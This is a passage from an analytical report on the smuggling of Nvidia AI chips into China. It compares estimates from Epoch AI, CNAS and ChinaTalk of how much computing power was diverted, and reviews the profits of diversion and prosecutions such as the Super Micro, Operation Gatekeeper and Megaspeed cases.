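A simplified version of the estimate uses the midpoint of each uncertain input. Three quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases come to about 191,000 H100-equivalents, and 80 per cent of that is 153,000. Epoch AI itself runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times and records the spread of the results.

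### How the detection rate changes the total

The tally covers only smuggling that has come to light. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI divides by a detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that journalists or authorities have discovered:

total = 153,000 ÷ detection rate

The table applies this formula to four detection rates. The last column leaves out Megaspeed, in case none of its missing chips went to China.

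| Detection rate | Total (H100-equivalents) | Total without Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,090,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 434,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 181,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 136,000 |

Nobody has measured the rate, and the estimated total falls by a factor of eight as the assumed rate rises from 10 to 80 per cent. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar spread for this calculation, with a median of about 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

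Epoch AI sets the median detection rate at about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it uses rates of 25 and 33 per cent. It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments. The main text of its report gives a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. The median is about the same in both places, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate. In the simplified calculation, however, the lowest total is 191,000 with the 80 per cent upper bound and 255,000 with the 60 per cent one.

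A single rate for all cases is also questionable, because investigators are more likely to notice a $2.5 billion scheme than a few dozen A100s. A rate of 25 per cent implies that undiscovered smuggling is three times as large as what has been discovered. If the two largest cases came to light because of their size, the share of computing power detected could be well above 25 per cent and the total correspondingly lower. On the other hand, the authorities may already know of some cases that look undetected but not have made them public. Epoch AI points out that a long time passed between BIS's hold on shipments to Super Micro's customer and the indictment that made the case public.

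### Dealers multiplied by sales

The second calculation follows a method that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist developed at CNAS. They multiplied the number of dealers selling controlled chips in China by the number of chips each sells.

For the number of dealers they relied on a *Wall Street Journal* report of July 2024, which found about 70 sellers advertising restricted Nvidia chips online. The reporters verified 25 of them. Some of the others may have had no chips, or one seller may have run several shops, while large dealers may not have advertised at all. CNAS therefore used a range of 38 to 150 dealers. For sales it used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month per dealer. The middle values of these ranges, on a scale of ratios, are about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month:

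75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips a year

This is not far from CNAS's published median of 140,000 for 2024, which also includes a second smuggling route. But the news reports CNAS collected suggest that dealers sell an average of only about 200 chips a year each, the bottom of the range it used. At that rate, seventy dealers would sell 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the published median.

CNAS used higher figures because several reports describe single orders of 2,000 chips or more and the largest dealers may have avoided reporters. This is reasonable, because a few large dealers could easily outsell all the rest. But most of the estimated volume then depends on a handful of large orders, which journalists learned about mainly from the sellers.

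CNAS assumed that the second route involved one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting at least 40 per cent of them. It estimated only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers used this route alongside the first in 2024. CNAS acknowledged that its method probably understates the difficulty of smuggling, because it focused on ways smuggling could succeed.

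Estimates have risen steeply as reporting has improved. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Grunewald and Fist guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would enter China that year. They thought a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year, and gave even odds that such an effort would exceed 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for 2024 was eleven times that number. Much of the increase is probably real, since reports from 2023 described sales of tens of chips and later ones described thousands. But the later estimate's assumptions also came from these reports, so the two papers do not measure a trend.

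Epoch AI adopted CNAS's range for the number of dealers in 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a number. It kept CNAS's range for sales except from April to July 2025, when the United States had cut off the H20. For those months it allowed for much larger dealers, because the *Financial Times* had reported that one, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million in chips. Epoch AI also assumed that dealers and brokers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips and scaled up the total to include the rest. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

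The *Financial Times* investigation also provides a rough check on the total for 2025. The newspaper found that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Four such quarters would give 176,000, a little over a third of the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the whole year. The higher figure is possible, since the reporters presumably saw only part of the trade. But the loss of the H20 had given buyers an extra reason to turn to smugglers in that period, so fewer chips may have been smuggled in other quarters.

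### How the two calculations combine

Epoch AI combines the two results by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the tally of cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the estimate from dealers, because both distributions have a long upper tail. A draw of several million from either one raises the average more than any low draw can lower it, since no draw can fall below zero.

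Averaging also makes the result look more certain. The bottom of the combined interval, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either separate interval. This extra precision would be justified if the errors in the two calculations were independent, because errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. But if press reports generally exaggerate the trade, both calculations will be too high and averaging will not correct them. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval.

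### Three estimates that share their evidence

A third estimate comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It uses CNAS's figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
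| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | No estimate | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

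The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI's chip count is about 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's, but its computing power estimate is more than 50 per cent higher because it assumes that about half the chips were B200s or B300s. Converting chips to H100 equivalents causes a smaller difference for 2024. ChinaTalk counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100s, but Epoch AI converts them to 103,000 because about a third of the chips in CNAS's model are A100s.

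This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would provide. ChinaTalk's total includes CNAS's figure, and half of Epoch AI's method follows CNAS's model and uses its ranges. All three draw on the same 2024 newspaper investigations. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk also use the *Financial Times* report and the Super Micro indictment, which may cover some of the same servers. A single case can change the results substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the news about Super Micro.

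In ChinaTalk's second article, Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese AI companies would need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power for the work they do. Zakaria, working separately, had counted nearly the same total supply, including computing power rented abroad. Comparing the two tests Zakaria's total but not his estimate of smuggling, because smuggled chips make up only about 16 per cent of that total. Smuggling could be close to zero or twice his estimate, and the two totals would still agree within their margins of error.

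Random inspections would give a much better answer. In 2023 CNAS proposed a register of exported chips from which BIS would pick some at random and ask the owners to produce them. If N chips out of a stock of S are missing, one random check has a chance of 1 − N/S of failing to find one. The number of checks needed to find at least one missing chip with probability p is

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

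With 10,000 chips missing from a stock of one million and p set at 90 per cent, the formula gives 229 checks. Smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates would take fewer checks to find, about 50 if 466,000 chips were missing from a stock of ten million. But BIS needs to know where each chip should be before it can check, and when CNAS made the proposal, BIS had no reliable way of knowing.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

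Customs statistics are the best available evidence that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. Customs officers normally record a shipment both when it leaves one country and when it enters another. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared the two sets of records for servers going from Malaysia to China. According to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

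Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Smugglers have to hide the servers from Malaysian officials and the American supplier, but they have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, because China does not enforce the US rules. If they described the servers falsely in Malaysia and accurately in China, the servers would appear only in the Chinese figures. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) records an attempt of this kind, in which the exporter declared 72 servers with advanced AI chips as computer components. The shipment was bound for another Asian country, which the OECD does not name.

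Such gaps also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who resells it to China, Chinese customs may list it as Malaysian although Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore. Malaysia makes enough servers for this to affect the trade figures. TrendForce (2025) reports that Taiwan's Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and that Super Micro's new plant there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Many servers contain no controlled chips, and until April 2025 servers with H20s could legally go to China.

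The gap can also grow when one customs office records a machine as a server and the other records it as parts or another kind of computer. Goods that pass through free-trade zones may also be missing from a country's export figures. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values leave them out, but this would normally account for only a few per cent. Together these causes could explain a large part of the gap, though an importer's figure six times the exporter's is unusual enough to need investigation.

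Malaysia received enough equipment to supply such a trade. Tom's Hardware reported in *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Much of this probably went into new data centres that international technology companies were building there.

If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases. The number would be lower if importers declared the higher prices that smuggled servers fetch in China. Either way, it would be less than a third of Epoch AI's median, a plausible share for one of several routes. This estimate should not be added to that median, because Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia and some of the same chips may be in both figures.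 The trade data make it more credible that smuggling is worth billions of dollars, but cannot establish whether the total is nearer 300,000 or one million H100-equivalents.

### Smuggling's share of China's computing power

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would make up about 20 per cent of the computing power in the country at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, 35 per cent at the median and 57 per cent at the top. ChinaTalk estimates about 25 per cent, because it has a lower figure for smuggling and a higher one for domestic production.

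ChinaTalk, whose count gives the most detail on lawful supply, estimates that China lawfully imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of them as H20s, and made about 904,000 itself. Huawei made about 700,000 of the domestic total, and companies such as Alibaba and Baidu made most of the rest. On these figures, smugglers brought in about as much computing power as lawful importers did. ChinaTalk calls this strange, but the export thresholds explain much of it, because after October 2022 lawful buyers could get only older or slower chips, while smugglers could bring in the best available. A B200 counts as about 17 times as many H100-equivalents as an H20.

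The smuggled share also depends on what the chips are used for. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, which matters most for training a model. Answering users' questions, known as inference, depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 is much better at that than its rating suggests. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 (range 1 to 40 per cent) and 6 per cent of the inference capacity (range 1 to 30 per cent). These figures are lower than Epoch AI's partly because they cover only 2024, before Blackwell chips such as the B200 reached China in quantity.

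Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of computing power in China, but warns that rated speed may not reflect real performance. If Huawei's chips deliver less than their rating, smuggled chips make up a larger share of China's useful capacity than of its rated capacity. However, Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well they work in large clusters. ChinaTalk's count also does not account for chips that have burnt out.

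Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. In a separate analysis of customs records, Epoch AI found that 72 per cent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Even if the high estimates of smuggling are right, the controls have left China with far less computing power than the United States.

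### The missing figures for 2026

CNAS's estimate covers only 2024, and the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates stop at the end of 2025. There is too little evidence from 2026 to extend them. The 72 servers seized in Kuala Lumpur and the 74 in the Taiwanese case of August 2026 would contain fewer than 1,200 chips at the usual eight per server. The two cases show that smuggling continued, but nobody knows what share of the total they represent.

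Smuggling could rise or fall. Epoch AI notes that the authorities broke up several major operations, which may have reduced the flow, and that the rules on lawful sales have loosened on paper. Lawful sales could quickly reduce the smuggled share of chips reaching China. By May 2026 the United States had approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, though Nvidia had delivered no H200s by late that month. If most of the approved chips were H200s and China let them in, they would supply more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

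Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks enough high-bandwidth memory. Chinese buyers who cannot get licensed chips will still have a reason to look for smuggled ones.

### The buyers behind the totals

None of these estimates shows whether the chips end up with large technology companies, universities, military laboratories or other users. The tally of cases counts chips that leave the lawful supply chain, and the dealer model counts sales inside China. But journalists sometimes learn who placed an order. Epoch AI quotes a report that the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, which is not an obvious customer for so many advanced AI chips.

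American investigators have little opportunity to find out more. CNAS reports that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Researchers who traced Western chips to Russia's armed forces could examine weapons that Ukrainian soldiers captured, but there is no comparable source of evidence in China.

The totals are even weaker evidence of what buyers knew. Someone who orders banned chips through a shell company probably knows that the sale breaks American law. A company that buys a server from a Chinese dealer may not ask how it entered the country, since the sale is legal in China, and a start-up that rents computing time may never learn which chips it is using. Epoch AI's model does not distinguish between these buyers. It counts chips that a company obtains through its own shell company as a resale, so a high total could mean either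 that a few large companies organised the smuggling themselves or that thousands of customers bought from brokers.

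## How diversion pays and who carries it out

A smuggled Nvidia server usually changes hands several times on its way to China. Typically a buyer in China pays a broker, who finds a company in a third country to order the servers and pose as their final user. This pass-through company buys from a server maker such as Super Micro, which gets its chips from Nvidia. Everyone in the chain earns money from the sale. But because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, the people who risk prosecution are mainly those outside China.

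### What a smuggled chip sells for

Epoch AI's database gives both a manufacturer's price and a resale price for two deals. In the first, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million at the manufacturer's price sold for $103 million. In the second, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million.

These prices show how many chips a smuggler could lose to seizure before the trade stopped paying. Suppose the smuggler pays C for chips that would fetch R in China and loses a share q of them on the way. The smuggler breaks even when the remaining chips sell for what the whole batch cost:

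(1 − q) × R = C

q = 1 − C ÷ R

This gives 1 − 50 ÷ 103, or about 51 per cent, for the first deal and 1 − 180 ÷ 230, or about 22 per cent, for the second. The table also shows how these rates change with two extra costs, taken separately. One is a handling cost of 10 per cent of the purchase price, for freight, storage and commissions. The other is a fine of twice the expected profit each time the authorities seize a batch.

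| | First deal | Second deal |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's price per chip | $25,000 | $37,500 |
| Resale price per chip | $51,500 | $47,900 |
| Gross profit | $53 million | $50 million |
| Break-even loss rate | 51% | 22% |
| Break-even rate with handling costs | 47% | 14% |
| Break-even rate with fines | 25% | 15% |

The two resale prices are close, and a third deal in the database, 2,400 chips for $120 million, comes to $50,000 a chip. The difference in profit therefore comes mostly from the purchase prices. Someone who can order directly from a server maker can absorb much larger losses than someone who buys from another middleman. The purchase prices are less certain than the resale prices, because they are manufacturer's prices and the smugglers may have paid more.

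Epoch AI suggests that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which implies that smugglers would break even if they lost between 33 and 50 per cent of their chips. In 2026, servers with B300 chips cost about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the US list price and near the top of Epoch AI's price range.

Epoch AI assumes a detection rate of about 25 per cent, which is higher than the second deal's break-even rate. Such deals may still be profitable, because investigators often discover a shipment long after the smuggler has delivered it and been paid. The smuggler loses the goods only if someone intercepts them in transit, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often that happens. The calculation also omits prison, which may deter a broker in Texas more than any fine.

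### Who gains and who takes the risk

Chinese buyers pay a high price and get no support from Nvidia, but they obtain chips that no lawful supplier will sell them. Once the chips are in China, their owner can treat them as ordinary property. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* describes Chinese filings, first reported by Bloomberg, in which companies pledged Nvidia hardware as security for loans. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, borrowed 96 million yuan against a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. It presumably did not expect regulators to confiscate the rack, since it listed it in a filing to them. The rack weighs more than 1,500 kilograms and is the kind of machine that Jensen Huang had called too big to smuggle, though nobody has established how it reached Shanghai.

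Brokers earn the markup and may need little money of their own. In a Texas case, a smuggler received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China and helped fund the purchases. When a buyer pays in advance, the buyer may bear some of the risk of seizure, and the broker mainly risks arrest.

A pass-through company needs to look like a believable customer, but it does not need much of a business. If it has few other customers and is put on the Entity List, it loses little beyond the trade it was set up for. A cloud company with real data centres could lose much more, because a listing also puts its lawful rentals at risk.

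For a server maker's sales staff, an order counts as a sale wherever the servers end up, but the company and its shareholders bear much of the cost if the order turns out to be illegal. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Super Micro's shares lost a third of their value the day after prosecutors announced their case.

Nvidia also earns the same amount whether a chip stays in Thailand or goes on to Shanghai. AI hardware is in short supply, so Nvidia could probably sell the same chip to someone else, which limits how much it gains from diversion. It also has limited knowledge of its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, so it often has no direct contract with the final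 user.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has asked whether Nvidia made enough effort to know its customers. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes him on sales to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies". Lawmakers said Huang had portrayed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it, The Korea Times reported. Shortly before they testified, Nvidia had formed an export control committee and promised to hire three compliance and security officers who would report to Huang.

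### The main cases and their status

The best-known cases differ greatly in how much anyone has admitted. The table gives the latest known position in each.

| Case | Alleged or admitted conduct | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion in sales to a pass-through company, with at least $510 million in servers going to China | One contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026; the company's co-founder denies the charges |
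| Operation Gatekeeper | Exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million in chips | A Texan businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men faced charges in December 2025 |
| Greg Lui | Smuggling of servers containing $300 million in chips | Charged in 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Diversion of an unknown number of chips | Under criminal investigation without charges; on the Entity List since November 2026; denies wrongdoing |
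| Taiwanese prosecution | Smuggling of 74 AI servers | Several people charged in August 2026 |
| TSMC and Sophgo | Manufacture of chips that ended up in a Huawei processor | Sophgo on the Entity List since January 2025; denies any business with Huawei |

### Super Micro and the Thai company

The Super Micro case is the largest that prosecutors have charged. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

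Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers and falsely claim that the company was the final user. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan, then to Southeast Asia and on to China.

The $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors explicitly trace to China allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Court papers call the buyer "Company-1". Press reports summarised by Engadget identify it as the Bangkok company OBON.

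On this account, people on the seller's side organised much of the scheme. The defendants allegedly discussed where in China to send the servers, but the Justice Department's summary names no Chinese customers, so it gives little indication of what they knew about American licences or whether they were companies, universities or other dealers.

Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in a statement quoted in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) that the alleged conduct violated its policies and compliance controls. The indictment partly supports this defence, because it accuses the men of using thousands of dummy servers to deceive the company's compliance staff. But it also describes a weak check in which, according to prosecutors, one auditor who should have been examining servers was being entertained at the buyer's expense while Sun supplied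 photographs.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but it does not prove the charges against the other two men or the full $2.5 billion. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the case.

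Another arrest followed later in 2026. US authorities accuse Greg Lui of smuggling servers containing $300 million worth of AI chips to China. If the allegation is true, more than one group was trading in very large orders.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in Texas to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025. According to court documents, Hsu and others knowingly exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going.

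The Chinese transfers to Hsu and his company came to almost a third of the chips' value, which is strong evidence that someone in China helped finance the scheme. The Justice Department did not say who sent the money. The buyers may have been ordinary customers paying deposits or partners who shared in the profits.

Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the whole operation. If all of this had been Hsu's chips, he would have lost about a third of his goods. The actual share was probably lower, since the total included cash and the operation covered other people too. A smuggler could absorb the loss of a third of his goods at the margins of the first deal, but not at those of the second.

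The accusations against two other men are more closely tied to established Chinese companies. Benlin Yuan ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that each conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company to get around the controls. In December 2025, both men were in custody awaiting further proceedings. A criminal complaint is not proof, and the allegations so far concern individuals. If prosecutors can show that the employees acted for the AI company, the case would be direct evidence that a Chinese technology firm took part in smuggling.

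Everyone arrested in these two American cases was in the United States. Chang, who worked in Taiwan, avoided arrest. Court records are therefore likely to overrepresent brokers with homes or businesses in America compared with those who stay in Hong Kong or mainland China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a different kind of company from the one in the Super Micro indictment. It has data centres and a large rental business, and it had a direct relationship with Nvidia until June 2025. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. According to IBTimes UK, Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

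Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed reportedly bought from the server maker Aivres and from Nvidia itself. If Megaspeed did divert chips, some may have been only one sale away from Nvidia. That makes one of Jensen Huang's explanations to senators, that chips leaked far down the supply chain through customers' customers, less convincing in Megaspeed's case.

US authorities opened their investigation in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, according to a government statement reported by Raj in *Explained*. Huang attributed the decision to Megaspeed's refusal to let Nvidia inspect every box. That may be true, but the government's request had also given Nvidia a strong reason to reconsider selling to Megaspeed.

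American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises together in 2025 and questioned Alice Huang, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. The Singaporean authorities did not find enough evidence to charge her. They let her leave but barred her from returning. They are investigating alleged false declarations about server purchases, and whether servers sent to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore does not enforce America's export controls but does not want companies to use the country to get around them.

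The main evidence for diversion is still that Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. The Shanghai loan filings add some circumstantial evidence. Shuoyao, which pledged the 72-chip rack, says it is a service provider for Megaspeed. Alice Huang has ties to investors in the data-centre project where the rack stands. Megaspeed also used a picture of that project in 2024 when it described its largest data centre to investors.

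Bloomberg examined the filings and found no evidence that Megaspeed had moved any chips to Shanghai. The rack's serial number led to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that is not among Megaspeed's reported suppliers. The connections between people and companies justify an investigation, but someone else could have supplied the hardware.

Megaspeed's rental contracts could also explain its huge purchases. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes internal records, reviewed by Reuters, that list Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions as one of the largest customers. One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another records an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million a system, so the deposit may have covered the full price. The records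 do not show that any hardware went to China or identify who finally used the computing power.

Diversion would have endangered these rental contracts, which were worth many times more than the profit from it. Epoch AI values the 50,000 unaccounted-for chips at about $1.7 billion, so selling them at 1.5 to 2 times that price would have produced a gross profit of roughly $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion. This is a reason to doubt that Megaspeed's owners would have approved large-scale diversion for profit alone, though it is a weaker reason if individual managers kept the proceeds or if Chinese customers insisted on having some of the machines in China.

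On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List. The reason was a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. This finding does not establish that diversion occurred. Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Malaysia's government said it would tell local data centres not to host or serve the seven companies.

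Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. He pointed out that the listing lacks "Footnote 4", a designation that extends an Entity List restriction to more foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. BIS rejects this reading. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already brings foreign-made advanced AI chips under US control anywhere in the world, so Megaspeed needs a licence for them. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS will presume that licence applications should be denied. McGuire's objection is stronger for lower-performance chips that the separate rule does not cover.

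### Two cases in Taiwan

Taiwan matters to the trade because companies there manufacture the chips and assemble many of the servers. The prosecution that began there in August 2026 concerns 74 servers, far fewer than in the Super Micro case. They would be worth $74 million at the grey-market price of $1 million for a B300 server, though they may have contained cheaper chips. The charges are unproven, but they show that some people in Taiwan now risk prosecution at home. That could matter to brokers who have so far stayed safe by avoiding the United States.

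The second case involves Huawei's own AI processors rather than Nvidia's. TSMC manufactures chips to its customers' designs, and US rules have barred it since 2020 from making advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor.

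Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, and Reuters reported in April that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. If Sophgo did order the chips for Huawei, the scheme had a different purpose from the resale of Nvidia servers, because Huawei would have gained parts for its own products. Those parts could have been worth far more to Huawei than any markup a broker might charge. Selling more Nvidia chips lawfully would do little to remove that motive.

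### The H20 ban as a test

Both Nvidia and its critics at CNAS expect smuggling to grow when buyers cannot get good chips legally. A rough test came in April 2025, when the United States stopped sales of the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over about three months. In July, Washington said it would allow H20 sales again.

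The size of the trade fits the prediction, but the *Financial Times* figure cannot show how much smuggling increased because there is no comparable count for the months before the ban. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates do not replace that count, because any increase in them partly reflects Epoch AI's assumption that the largest dealers could sell more during the ban.

Some of the smuggling also began earlier. Hsu and his associates started exporting H100s and H200s in October 2024, when Chinese companies could still buy H20s lawfully. According to the Super Micro indictment, that alleged scheme began around October 2023. The $510 million in servers that allegedly reached China in late April and early May 2025 would make up about half of the *Financial Times* total if it included them, but Epoch AI could not establish how much the two overlap. A scheme of that size probably placed many of its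 orders before the ban began.

At about the same time, Nvidia's B200 was becoming available, and the *Financial Times* found it to be the most sought-after chip on the black market. The United States had never allowed its sale to China, so some buyers would have turned to smugglers even if the H20 had remained on sale. Companies were also preparing for the worldwide licence rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May 2025 until the Trump administration dropped it. That deadline gave smugglers a reason to hurry that was unrelated to the H20.

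Judging by price, the H20 was probably a poor substitute for many smuggled chips. Before the ban, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, or about $82,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion in smuggled chips to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or $23,000 each. A buyer who mainly wanted raw processing speed could therefore get it from smuggled chips for less than a third of the price of lawful H20s, even after the dealers' markup.

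Smuggled chips compare less well with the H20 for inference, because the H20 is better at inference than its processing speed suggests and lawful H20s came with Nvidia's support. Companies that had planned to buy H20s for inference may well have gone to dealers when the supply stopped. Companies training large models had a reason to buy from dealers both before and after the ban.

Epoch AI noted an apparent fall in grey-market demand after the July announcement. The fall began before Washington had granted any H20 licences, so buyers were probably waiting for lawful chips they expected soon. This is the best evidence from the episode that lawful supply draws customers away from smugglers, but it covers only the short period before Beijing restricted H20 imports.

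The H200 would provide a better test because it has the same total processing performance as the H100, one of the main chips sold on the black market in 2024. But Nvidia had delivered none of the approved H200s by late May 2026. Approvals alone do not relieve a shortage, so the high grey-market prices of 2026 are not evidence against the theory. If large deliveries begin, black-market prices for H100s and H200s should fall towards the manufacturer's price. Prices for B300s may stay high, because BIS still applies a presumption of denial to export licences for them, and buyers who want the fastest chips would have no lawful supplier.

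## Which Chinese institutions and companies use restricted chips

American indictments contain little information about the buyers in China, but Chinese universities, government institutes and military units often buy through public tenders, many of which name a specific Nvidia chip. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish nothing comparable, so the evidence on them comes from unnamed officials, journalists' sources and, since November 2026, a technical analysis of the AI models.

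### How much a procurement record proves

A tender shows that an institution wanted a chip, but it may not have found a supplier able to provide it. An award notice is better evidence, because it names a supplier and usually a price. Chinese law also requires procurement agencies to verify that suppliers can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, according to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Public records rarely document delivery, but most of the tenders in an earlier Reuters review made payment depend on delivery and installation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite sanctions, Chinese military, universities, and government bodies procure Nvidia GPUs*.

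Even a completed purchase does not prove that the buyer broke American law, because the buyer may not have known that the chip was exported illegally.

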